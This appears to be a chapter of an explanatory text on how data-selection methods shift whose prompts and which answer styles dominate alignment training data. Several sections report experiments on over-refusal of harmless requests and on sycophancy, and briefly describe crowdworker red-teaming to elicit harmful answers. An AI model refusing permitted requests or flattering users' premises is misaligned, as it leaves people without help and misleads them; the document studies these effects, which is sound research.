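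*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to explain a large polling failure. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 points. In April its error was as large as one would expect from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from an address list, stayed close to the official figures. About one adult in a thousand answered the Facebook survey each week, so the middle factor was about 32. A correlation of 0.01 between answering and being vaccinated would therefore produce an error of 16 points, and collecting more responses in the same way would barely have reduced the error.

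### A pool of three clusters

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts in three clusters: 900 everyday questions, 90 questions about a specialised hobby, and ten prompts unlike any of the others. The developer draws ten at random from each cluster, as a cluster-balancing diversity filter would.

| Cluster size | Share of pool | Chance of survival | Share of selection | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
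| 900 | 90% | 1.1% | 33.3% | 0.37 |
| 90 | 9% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1% | 100% | 33.3% | 33 |

A prompt in the smallest cluster has 90 times the weight of an everyday question. Suppose 80% of the people who asked everyday questions prefer short answers, compared with 50% in the hobby cluster and 20% in the smallest. Short answers are then preferred by 76.7% of people in the pool, but by an expected 50% in the selection. More than two thirds of the covariance behind this shift comes from the smallest cluster, which holds 1% of the prompts in the pool.

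Survey statisticians often deal with unequal chances of selection, in many cases ones they created deliberately. The standard correction is to give each person in the sample a weight equal to 1 divided by their chance of selection. In *weightflow*, Ferreira (2026) describes this as the starting point for official household surveys. Here the weights are 90 for an everyday question, 9 for a hobby question and 1 for a prompt in the smallest cluster. Applying them returns the shares to 90%, 9% and 1%, and the expected preference for short answers to 76.7%.

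This repair costs precision. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple measure of the loss in 1965, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{10\,(90^2+9^2+1^2)}\approx 12.$$

The 30 weighted prompts estimate the pool's average about as precisely as 12 prompts drawn at random would, because ten of them carry 90% of the weight. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the attribute, as *balance* (2023), a description of another survey-weighting package, notes. That is false here because the clusters differ in their preferences. But an exact calculation with the preferences above gives between 13 and 14, which is close to the formula's 12.

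A developer can recover some precision by capping the largest weights. With a cap of 20, the effective sample size rises to about 19, but the everyday questions have 67% of the total weight instead of 90%. Ferreira describes how to choose the cap by minimising an estimate of squared bias plus variance.

The balanced draw has an advantage that the effective sample size doesn't measure, which is that it always includes the small clusters. A random draw of 30 prompts would miss the smallest cluster about three times in four, and the developer would learn nothing about it. Drawing ten prompts from each cluster and then weighting them gives usable information about small clusters without exaggerating their share. Without the weighting, small clusters count for too much. This happens by default because the ordinary training loss counts every kept example equally.

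Even the weighted version works only if every kind of prompt has some chance of selection and the draw within each cluster is random. If a selector excludes a cluster, as facility location excluded the outlier on the line, no weight can restore it. Farthest-first selection violates the second condition because it would pick everyday questions from the edges of their cluster. A weight of 90 would then make each of them stand for 90 prompts it does not resemble.

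Weights also correct only for attributes that the developer has measured. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample in March 2021, compared with 39% of American adults. Measuring more attributes may not be enough. The US Census Bureau's survey also adjusted for education, race and ethnicity, and Bradley and colleagues found that it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Similarly, weighting prompts by topic will restore the topics' shares, but how far it restores the shares of different users depends on how strongly users and topics are correlated.

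Weighting may also have little lasting effect on large neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights as unequal as 256 to 1 changed standard networks early in training, but that the effect faded until it was indistinguishable from no weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on simple synthetic data and small photographs and reached the same conclusion. A likely reason is that a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left for the weights to multiply.

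That explanation also suggests that weights should still matter when annotators disagree about the same pair of answers, because no score can match all their preferences and the weights determine the compromise. Discarding an example gives it a weight of zero, and a network cannot fit an example it is not trained on. It may therefore be harder to restore the original shares by weighting than it was to change them by discarding examples.

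### From prompts to people

Selectors usually score prompts, but those scores also change how much weight the people who wrote the prompts get. Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts contains 50 near-copies from one user, 50 varied prompts from another, and one distinct prompt from each of 900 other people. Semantic deduplication leaves 951 prompts. The first user's share falls from 5% of the data to about 0.1%, a selection ratio of 0.02, while the second user keeps all 50 prompts and has a ratio of 1.05.

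Each of the other 900 people also has a ratio of 1.05, so the user with varied prompts still counts 50 times as much as any of them. Deduplication gives equal weight to each distinct conversation instead of every conversation, but neither approach gives people equal weight. A cap on prompts per user, such as OpenAI's limit of 200, comes closer.

The 50 near-copies could have come from a script, or from someone who kept rewording a question because the model kept getting it wrong. A developer might well want to discount the script's copies and give more weight to the person's, but the two sets may have similar embeddings.

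WildChat, the public collection that supplied many of the Olmo team's prompts, shows how much a few sources can contribute. It came from a free chatbot service that, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), required no account and lacked a regular account's usage limits. *Trust No Bot* (2024) compares two ways of sampling the collection. Writing stories is the most common task in a plain random sample of conversations, but it falls to fifth when the sample is adjusted for users' IP addresses, behind explanations, looking up information, writing code and editing text. A few very active users account for the difference, so a filter that limits how much each user contributes also changes the apparent demand for fiction.

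Automated use has an even larger effect. Hicke and Tomlinson searched a later version of WildChat for templates, meaning the same first 500 characters shared by at least 100 conversations. They found 774, and the conversations that used them made up 39% of the dataset. A rule like OpenAI's for shared openings would cut these conversations from more than a million to 774 and raise the weight of every other conversation by 64%. A milder filter has a smaller effect. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) removed near-duplicates from the English conversations in an earlier version, which reduced them from 478,498 to 384,336 and raised the weight of each conversation without a duplicate by about a quarter.

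But a template does not always correspond to one person. The most common one, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a playful chatbot called Zexy for a group on the gaming platform Blockman Go. Many different players probably talked to it. A rule based on shared openings would reduce all these conversations to one, even though they shared only the instruction a programmer had placed before the players' messages.

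Counting by internet address has the opposite weakness, because many people can share one address. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks because they had unusually many conversations or because their users appeared to be in many places or wrote in many languages. These addresses had produced 677,000 conversations, about 218 each, while the 1.8 million addresses that remained averaged 1.4. If some of the removed addresses belonged to universities or offices, a cap per address would limit a whole institution to as many conversations as one person.

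It is unclear whether novelty scores favour heavy users in general, and the answer would depend on the embedding and the selector. Copilot's most active users wrote more complex messages from the beginning, which might make their prompts look more novel. But over time each user covered roughly 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject, which would make their later prompts look repetitive. The weights also affect annotators, because the judgments of someone who rates mostly everyday prompts count for less when those prompts are given less weight.

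### Effects on a model's behaviour

The arithmetic shows how the data changes, but not how much a model trained on it will change. Zeng and colleagues tested this in July 2026. Their pool contained about 300,000 instructions with written answers, drawn from general conversation, mathematics, programming and examples of refusing unsafe requests. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that could already follow instructions, and used no preference training. Each selector could keep 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the pool. They measured these shares in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) so that selectors favouring long answers would not end up with more training text. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

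The loss selector chose examples that the current model predicted badly, which makes it a difficulty rule. The quality selector used scores for features such as clarity and completeness, and the diversity selector spread its choices across the embedding space. A fourth selector, alignment-aware selection, is discussed below. The table gives the results when each selector kept 10% of the pool.

| Selector | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Answer length (tokens) | Truthfulness | Sycophancy |
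|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 42.1 | 24.7 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 42.8 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 42.6 | 25.4 |
| Alignment-aware | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 190 | 42.9 | 25.2 |

The loss and quality selectors produced models with task scores only 0.8 points apart, but the quality model refused harmful requests 8.2 points more often. It also refused harmless requests more often than any other model. Task scores alone would not have shown these differences.

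The diversity selector changed behaviour less than the loss and quality selectors on every measure in the table. It also improved the task score less, so it may simply have been a weaker intervention. Dividing each change by the gain in task score tests this. Per point gained, the diversity selector still changed refusals, length and sycophancy the least, but quality selection changed truthfulness less. This counts against the simple worry that seeking variety distorts a model more than other kinds of selection. On this evidence, a developer worried about unintended behaviour changes has more reason to examine the quality scores.

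Zeng and colleagues also labelled the answers in the pool and compared how often each label appeared before and after selection. Their "enrichment ratios" are selection ratios for kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Loss | Quality | Diversity | Alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Refusals | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Hedging | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
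| Agreement with the user's premise | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

For two attributes, the data and the model's behaviour match well. The higher a selector's ratio for long answers, the longer the model's answers, and the higher its ratio for agreement, the more sycophantic the model. With so few selectors, this is suggestive but not conclusive.

Refusals fit this pattern less well. The loss selector over-represented answers with refusal language by a quarter, yet the model trained on its selection refused harmful requests less often, and harmless requests more often, than the model trained on a random selection. The refusal label may be too broad for its selection ratio to predict behaviour, because it groups examples that teach different things. A selector that looks for surprising examples could favour refusals of borderline requests over refusals of plainly dangerous ones, and the table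 would count both as refusals.

Alignment-aware selection tries to keep the benefits of quality selection while holding these ratios near 1. Leaving out a term for topic coverage, it chooses the set $S$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S} s_i-\rho\,\big\lVert \bar a_{\text{sel}}-\bar a\big\rVert^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the quality score, $\bar a$ now stands for a list of attribute averages, and $\rho$ is here the strength of the penalty. The difference inside the penalty is the covariance from earlier, calculated for each attribute. The method gave up only 0.2 points of the task score and brought refusals of harmless requests down from 14.4% to 10.5%.

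Balancing topics alone reduced the drift in answer length much less than balancing style did. On a measure of that drift, quality selection scored 12.3, which fell to 10.8 with balanced topics and to 4.4 with balanced style. As with the vaccine surveys, correcting the shares of one attribute can leave another almost as distorted as before.

The paper also combines its behavioural measures into a drift total for each selector, but the reported totals do not fit its formula. The formula divides each change by that measure's standard deviation across random-selection seeds, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. The loss selector's total is 0.42, although its answers were 18 tokens longer than the random model's. A total that low would require standard deviations of at least 43 tokens for answer length and ten points for refusals of harmful requests. With that much noise,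 none of the differences in the table would be meaningful, yet the task score varied by only 0.4 points. The formula allows extra weights that could shrink the totals, but the paper reports none.

The separate measures are a better guide, but they have gaps too. Only the task score comes with a margin of error, so some of the diversity selector's small changes could be chance. Tests of calibration and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) were planned, but the paper's tables don't include their scores. For budgets other than 10%, the paper gives only task scores and drift totals. Those totals fall as the budget rises, as would be expected with a less strict filter, and they rank the selectors in the same order each time.

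The diversity result is also hard to tie to a particular selection rule, because Zeng and colleagues say their selector used embedding coverage, clustering or farthest-first selection, but not which one they ran. On the line of 102 prompts, whether the outlier was kept depended on which of these methods was used.

The experiment measured how a model behaves, so it doesn't show whose views the model learned. The pool's labels describe answers and don't record who asked the questions or who would have preferred a different reply. Broad categories can also have ratios close to 1 even when people's weights are very unequal. If long answers were equally common in all three clusters of the earlier example, the balanced draw would give long answers an expected ratio of exactly 1, while the people in the smallest cluster would still have a ratio of 33.

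## Outliers: rare users, errors and hostile prompts

The smallest cluster in the earlier example held ten prompts unlike any others in the pool, and balancing the clusters gave each of these prompts 90 times the weight of an everyday question. Whether that is a good use of training data depends on what the prompts are.

An outlier is an example far from the bulk of the pool. It may express a legitimate but uncommon need, like a crofter's question in Shetland dialect about a lame sheep. It may be an error, like a recipe request in which a faulty export has turned half the letters into symbols. Or it may be a hostile prompt, which a tester or an attacker writes to make a model misbehave, like a request for help with robbing a bank. A developer will usually want to keep the crofter's question, discard the garbled request and train the model to refuse to help with the robbery.

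A novelty score reduces each prompt to one number, so a rare user's prompt, an error and a hostile prompt can all score the same. In the example of 102 prompts on a line, any of the three could be the outlier at 20. A full embedding would probably place them in different directions from the other prompts, but a rule based on distance ignores direction. And a developer can learn little from a direction until somebody has read some of the prompts that lie there.

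In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured how well distance alone picks out hostile prompts. They used two sets of conversations with the company's models. In one, crowdworkers asked for help, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful answers. The team scored prompts by their distance from the helpful set, using the numbers a language model computes internally when processing text. When they compared a random hostile prompt with a random helpful one, the hostile prompt was farther away about 85% of the time. Giving the detector just ten hostile examples raised this to 94%.

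Those figures are less impressive when hostile prompts are rare. If 5% of the prompts in a pool are hostile, and the distances for hostile and harmless prompts follow bell curves of the same width, only about 36% of the farthest 5% of prompts are hostile with the 85% detector. With the 94% detector, which uses ten labelled examples, the share rises to 58%, but many of the prompts that look most suspicious are still harmless.

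Errors are harder to separate from rare users. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them so small that any sample includes some of them only once. A mislabelled example from a large subpopulation can be detected by comparing it with similar examples, but this is impossible when it is the only one of its kind. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, concludes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations. Likewise, if one annotator judged the only Shetland prompt and clicked on the wrong answer, there would be no other comparison to check it against.

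### Outliers that models cannot learn

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found in *Mind Your Outliers!* that selectors can fill a training set with examples a model learns nothing from. They tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They used five models and four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. Some methods chose questions the model was uncertain about, and others used Sener and Savarese's distance rule. Each model started with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool, and the selector added another 10% in each round. Some methods did worse than random selection, and none did better except for a slight gain with one simple model on a small set of sports questions.

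To find out why, the team trained a model on a whole pool and tracked the probability it gave to each correct answer. For 25 to 30% of the questions, that probability stayed low throughout training. The selectors had been choosing these questions first. Uncertainty rules chose them because the model was unsure of the answers, and distance rules because they differed from the questions already labelled. Since the model learned nothing from them, they stayed uncertain and different, and the selectors kept choosing more of them.

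When Karamcheti and colleagues read a random sample of these questions from the two large datasets, every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some were badly posed, such as "what is on the shelf?" for a shelf with several things on it. Others asked for the first word written on a car, which is a good question that a blind person using a picture-description app might need answered. The models of 2021 could not read text in pictures, but current ones can, so an example that is useless for training one model may be valuable for training a later one.

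Removing half the pool, mostly these hard questions, made the selectors two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing only a tenth helped much less. This is good evidence about the cause, but the fix is impractical because the team needed labels for the entire pool to find the questions to remove, and active learning is meant to avoid that much labeling.

Qin, Liu and Liu describe a similar problem in preference training in *DIVE* (January 2025). They had a seven-billion-parameter model write 10 or 50 solutions to each of several thousand maths problems. They then paired solutions that had correct final answers with ones that didn't, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They repeated this for up to six rounds. To stop the solutions from becoming more alike, they used a selector that repeatedly added the solution that most increased the diversity of the selection. They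 observed that pursuing diversity alone "can negatively impact model accuracy", and suspected that the selector was picking poor, outlying solutions.

Qin and colleagues dealt with this by removing extreme outliers before selecting for diversity. With 50 solutions per problem on a set of school-level questions, a measure of varied wording in correct solutions rose from 0.309 to 0.440, while accuracy barely changed (71.8% before, 71.6% after). But they give no figures for the selector without the filter, so we don't know how much harm the outliers caused, and their explanation for that harm remains a hypothesis.

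They describe the filter as a way to maintain quality, but it measures only how unusual a solution is. That is less risky for maths, where the team had already checked the final answers and knew which unusual solutions had reached the right result. Users' prompts have no such check, so the same filter would treat the crofter's question and the garbled recipe alike.

### Removing outliers first

The filter in *DIVE*, Isolation Forest, makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to isolate each example. On the line of prompts, the first cut falls between 0 and 20. Half the time it falls between 10 and 20 and isolates the outlier immediately. Isolating the prompt at 5 takes a cut in the narrow gap on each side of it. Prompts from a small group of users have few close neighbours, so they tend to take fewer cuts to isolate than prompts from a large group, whatever the users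 are asking.

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested this on simulated people. They created two groups of 1,000 with the same rate of true outliers, then randomly removed up to 80% of one group. Isolation Forest flagged the shrunken group too often, while another detector flagged it less. So a developer can't assume that every outlier filter treats a minority the same way. The simulated data had 15 features, and embeddings of real prompts could behave differently.

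Developers face a dilemma because selecting outliers can bring in errors and hostile prompts, while removing outliers can exclude people with rare needs. Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts contains 30 outliers, of which 12 come from people with rare needs, ten are errors and eight are hostile. A distance rule choosing 100 prompts might well take all 30. The people with rare needs then have a selection ratio of 10, but so do the errors and hostile prompts. If the developer first removes the 30 most distant prompts, that eliminates the errors and hostile prompts but reduces the ratio for rare needs to 0. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), theories of memorisation assume that removing small subpopulations lowers accuracy on the cases that depend on them and leaves unrelated cases unaffected. If so, a developer who watches only an average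 score could easily miss the loss.

In *FairOD*, Shekhar and Shah (2020) argue that flagging outliers is unjust when belonging to a minority is unrelated to risk. Their detector aims to flag the same proportion of every group. For a pool of prompts, this would keep each group's selection ratio near 1 at the filtering stage. However, training the detector requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and developers seldom know that about the people who write prompts. Equal proportions would also be the wrong target if one group's prompts contained more errors, for example because an app used mainly in one country was corrupting them.

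People could read the outliers instead. In a pool the size of Yang and colleagues' 396,000 conversations, 3% is about 12,000 prompts, or 200 hours of reading at one a minute. A large developer could manage that. But a reader who doesn't know Shetland dialect may take it for noise, so the result would still depend on who did the reading.

### Hostile prompts in alignment data

Developers add hostile prompts to alignment data on purpose, because one harmful answer can do far more damage than many clumsy ones, and ordinary conversations might contain too few hostile prompts to train on. Anthropic therefore paid crowdworkers to write them. At each turn of a conversation, the crowdworker saw two answers from the model and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic then trained the reward model to prefer the less harmful answer.

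In the first batch of Anthropic's data, 42,000 of the 86,000 comparisons (49%) came from these hostile conversations. Later batches were almost entirely about helpfulness, which brought the share down to 44,000 of 162,000, or 27%. A typical conversation supplied about four comparisons. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of all the data, so much of what the model learned about hostile users probably came from the habits of a few people.

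A novelty-seeking selector could raise the hostile share further without anyone intending it. In the bell-curve example above, keeping only the farthest twentieth of the pool raised the hostile share from 5% to 36%, a selection ratio of about 7. But in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the diversity selector over-represented answers with refusal language by only 3%. Deliberate collection probably has a much larger effect than accidental selection.

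Over-representation changes what a model can infer from a cue. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 borderline prompts, of which 50 (5%) are hostile and the rest harmless. The word "morphine" appears in 30% of the hostile prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, which is 15 hostile prompts and 95 harmless ones. A prompt containing the word therefore has a 14% chance of being hostile.

Now suppose a selector produces a training set with 500 hostile and 500 harmless prompts. The word appears in 150 of the hostile prompts and 50 of the harmless ones, so it implies a 75% chance of hostility. If $q$ is the hostile share of the prompts,

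$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{cue})=\frac{3q}{3q+(1-q)}.$$

In both cases, the word is three times as common in hostile prompts as in other prompts. Only $q$ has changed, but training on the selected set would favor refusing a nurse's question about doses.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Language models do learn cues of this kind. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests from a safety dataset to remove the harm but keep the rest. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. Before safety training, an "uncensored" Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After fine-tuning on the harmful requests alone, it refused all of these harmless versions. When harmful examples had a weight of 0.2 in the loss and ordinary harmless examples a weight of 0.8,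 it still refused 71%. It refused 45% of looser paraphrases that left out details such as the filing cabinet. The model was therefore most likely to refuse the harmless requests that most resembled its training data.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on hostile prompts. The crowdworkers had also chosen the more harmful answer at each turn, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a tactful reply. The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

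Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested the effect of the mixture more directly. They fine-tuned a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests, and varied only the amount of general data. As general data rose from 10% to 50% of the mixture, the share of harmless requests the model refused fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, but it rose to 11.8% when general data reached 60%. The model refused 100% of harmful requests when general data made up 30% or less of the mixture, and between 87.5% and 93.8% when it made up more.

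The overall fall is probably real, but the rise at the end could easily be chance, because it amounts to two more refusals on 34 harmless test requests and each mixture had only one training run. Adding general data cut the share of refusals in the training set from 76% to 34%, but on these numbers it also enlarged the set from about 2,000 examples to 4,500. The model therefore trained for longer as well as on a different mixture.

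Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, compared training a model on hostile prompts alone with training it on a mix of hostile prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. They measured each hostile prompt's difficulty by how often an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave a harmful answer in 64 attempts. They then trained the model to give safe answers to either the hardest half of the usable prompts or a random half, about 1,200 in each case. In the mixed versions, they alternated the hostile prompts with an equal number of harmless ones.

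| Training data | Harmful answers to hostile prompts | Refuses harmless look-alikes | Refuses plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest hostile prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random hostile prompts | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest hostile prompts, with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
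| Random hostile prompts, with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training only on hostile prompts made the model refuse about a third of plain harmless requests. Training on plain harmless prompts barely changed the model's original refusal rate, so the hostile data was responsible. Adding harmless prompts that resemble hostile ones cut the refusals by more than half, but the model gave a few more harmful answers. Even then, it refused plain requests at least three times as often as it had before training.

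With look-alikes in the mixture, using the hardest prompts instead of random ones reduced harmful answers by about a third but raised refusals of look-alikes by 19 percentage points. A smaller model showed the same pattern. A developer who judged the selector only on hostile prompts would not see that users with harmless requests were being refused more often.

The kind of harmless data can matter more than the amount. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. Their Llama 3 model refused 96% of school-level maths problems when trained with the general examples, but only 1% when trained with the rewrites. On OR-Bench, a difficult test of excessive refusal, the rate fell from nearly 100% to 59%, still well above the 17% before safety training. Harmful requests also succeeded more often with the rewrites, 8% of the time on one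 benchmark compared with 1.4%.

The wording of the refusals in a dataset may also contribute to false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety answers into a statement of refusal and an explanation of the reasons, and identifies the statement as a cause of false refusals. So the share of hostile prompts in a dataset isn't enough to predict how often a model will refuse harmless requests.

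These 2026 experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters, and the largest models may be less sensitive to the mixture. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on hostile comparisons by ten, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

### When severe harm justifies oversampling

A developer may reasonably refuse a request that has only a 14% chance of being hostile if the possible harm is severe enough. Let $P$ be the chance that the request is hostile. Refusing is the better choice when

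$$P\times\text{cost of a harmful answer}>(1-P)\times\text{cost of a needless refusal}.$$

At 14%, refusal is justified if a harmful answer is more than about 6.3 times as bad as a needless refusal. Helping with a weapon that could kill thousands is plainly that bad, but helping to write an insult probably isn't. At 75%, refusal would be justified even if the harmful answer were only half as bad as the needless refusal.

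Raising the hostile share from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds of hostility by 19. If the developer makes no correction, this has the same effect on the decision as counting every harmful answer as 19 times worse. The factor of 19 comes from the mixture and applies equally to the weapon and the insult. It would be better to estimate the 14% correctly and then decide separately how much weight to give each kind of harm.

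Oversampling can still be useful for learning which cues matter, since 50 hostile prompts may be too few to learn from. It can then be corrected by giving each hostile prompt a weight of 0.1 and each harmless one a weight of 1.9, or by dividing the model's odds of hostility by 19 after training, which turns 3 to 1 into 3 to 19. Dividing the odds requires a model that produces a probability of hostility, such as a separate classifier. Weighting may have little lasting effect on a large network, as earlier experiments found.

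Another way to correct the model is to add matched harmless prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs requests about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other asking the model to argue for a side. Adding these pairs sharply reduced false refusals of borderline requests. The pairs weaken a misleading cue but don't restore the true share of hostile prompts, so a developer would still need to test the model on borderline requests in their natural proportions. In the morphine example, refusing every prompt that contains "morphine" would turn away 95 harmless users to stop 15 hostile ones.

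Developers may not need so many hostile prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training data and the model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added only 1% of safety data when fine-tuning a Llama 3 model for other tasks. Attacks succeeded 59% of the time on average when the safety examples were chosen at random, but 14% of the time when they were chosen because the model's own answers fell furthest short of a safe refusal. Even with this little safety data, better safety generally came with more refusals of harmless requests across three models.

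An outlier filter could undo some of the benefit of matched prompts. Harmless requests that resemble hostile ones, such as a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose, are often unusual themselves. If the filter discards such questions and the developer then adds hostile prompts about poison, most of the training examples on the topic will be requests the model should refuse.

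## Groups: who is lost or kept when data is pruned

Pruning a dataset, which means discarding part of it before training, can change a group's share of the data and how well the trained model works for that group. Either can change without the other. If a selector halves crofters' share of the questions but leaves several hundred of theirs, the model may answer crofters as well as before. A selector could also keep their share at 1% but leave only three of their questions, which may be too few for the model to learn from.

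*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the second case with pictures of birds. In the training set of the Waterbirds benchmark, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a model can classify most of the pictures correctly from the background alone. The team trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random samples, which keep every group's expected share the same. Average accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the model's worst group fell substantially.

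### Semantic deduplication

SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues published in 2023, is a widely copied form of semantic deduplication. An encoder model first produces an embedding of every image. K-means then sorts the images into clusters, and SemDeDup compares images only within each cluster. Comparing every pair in a collection of 375 million images would take about $10^{17}$ comparisons, and dividing the collection into 50,000 equal clusters cuts this by a factor of 50,000. Images whose similarity exceeds a threshold count as duplicates. From each set of duplicates, SemDeDup keeps the image farthest from the centre of its cluster, so it would keep the least typical of ten photographs from the same hospital shoot.

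In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how pruning affects the people in the pictures. They trained models to match images with text, using either the 375 million captioned web images still available from LAION-400M or the half that SemDeDup kept. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the correct label was among the model's top five guesses 89.9% of the time with the full data and 89.7% with half of it.

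The team then measured how often each model recognised people in 52 categories, mostly occupations, and compared groups within each category. The table shows the gaps in percentage points and includes the team's own method, FairDeDup, which also kept half the images.

| Gap between groups | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
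| Lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin, largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger, largest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Middle-aged and older, largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps, had mixed effects for skin tone and slightly narrowed the age gaps. Many of the changes are about one point or less, and the team reports one model for each version of the data, so some could be due to chance. A second test, in which the models searched a set of face photographs for descriptions such as "a smart person", also supports the gender result. The favoured gender's share of the top 1,000 results exceeded its share of the photographs by about 13% with the full data and 17% after SemDeDup.

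These tests measure the trained model. They don't show how the groups' shares of the data changed, because LAION-400M has no labels for the people in it. Slyman and colleagues therefore deduplicated a smaller set of about 50,000 labelled pictures ten times, using different random clusters each time. The share of people whose gender presentation was feminine, non-binary or other fell from 32.92% to 31.91%. The share with darker or unclassified skin tones fell from 51.28% to 50.46%, and the share outside the middle age group fell from 44.74% to 43.62%.

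These losses are consistent but small. The selection ratios are between 0.97 and 0.98, and a picture from one of these groups was 3 to 5% less likely to survive than a picture from the corresponding majority. ("Majority" is loose here, since lighter-skinned people made up slightly under half of the set.) A shift of one point in the data probably does not fully explain why the largest gender gap rose from 30.3 to 34.6 points. But the smaller set comes from a different source, and LAION-400M may have lost more.

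FairDeDup changes only the last step, the choice of which duplicate to keep. The team wrote descriptions of 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, the method tracks how closely the images kept so far match each description. If they match "an elderly woman" least, it next keeps the duplicate that matches that description best. In the labelled test, this recovered nearly three quarters of the lost share for skin tone and just under two fifths for gender and age.

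FairDeDup has limits. It worsened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people, and it can help only groups that someone has thought to describe. It also works on one cluster at a time. If k-means puts male and female dancers in separate clusters, most sets of duplicates contain only one gender, so the choice of which duplicate to keep doesn't affect the gender balance.

### Why deduplication might remove more of a small group

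One hypothesis is that the encoder gives members of a less familiar group embeddings that are too similar, so deduplication treats pictures of different people as duplicates. Suppose a pool contains 900 pictures of one group and 100 of another, each of a different person, so none is a real duplicate. If deduplication removes 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, 810 and 70 pictures remain, and the smaller group's share falls from 10% to 8%.

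Slyman and colleagues warn that deduplication inherits the encoder's biases, but they did not test this explanation. Their labelled result is consistent with it, but also with other explanations. A smaller group's pictures could actually be more repetitive, perhaps because many come from the same few photo agencies. SemDeDup also tends to keep images far from a cluster's centre, which could favour the majority in some clusters.

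FairDeDup's partial success implies that at least some sets of duplicates included people from more than one group, because otherwise choosing a different survivor would not change any group's share. In those sets the encoder had missed differences between groups, which is not what the hypothesis describes. A direct test would give the encoder pairs of pictures that people had judged to be different, and compare how often it treated them as duplicates for each group.

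### When whole classes disappear

Deduplication discards only near-copies. Other selection methods rank every example in the pool and can discard much more data. Researchers have mostly studied how these methods affect image classes, such as "black swan", rather than groups of people.

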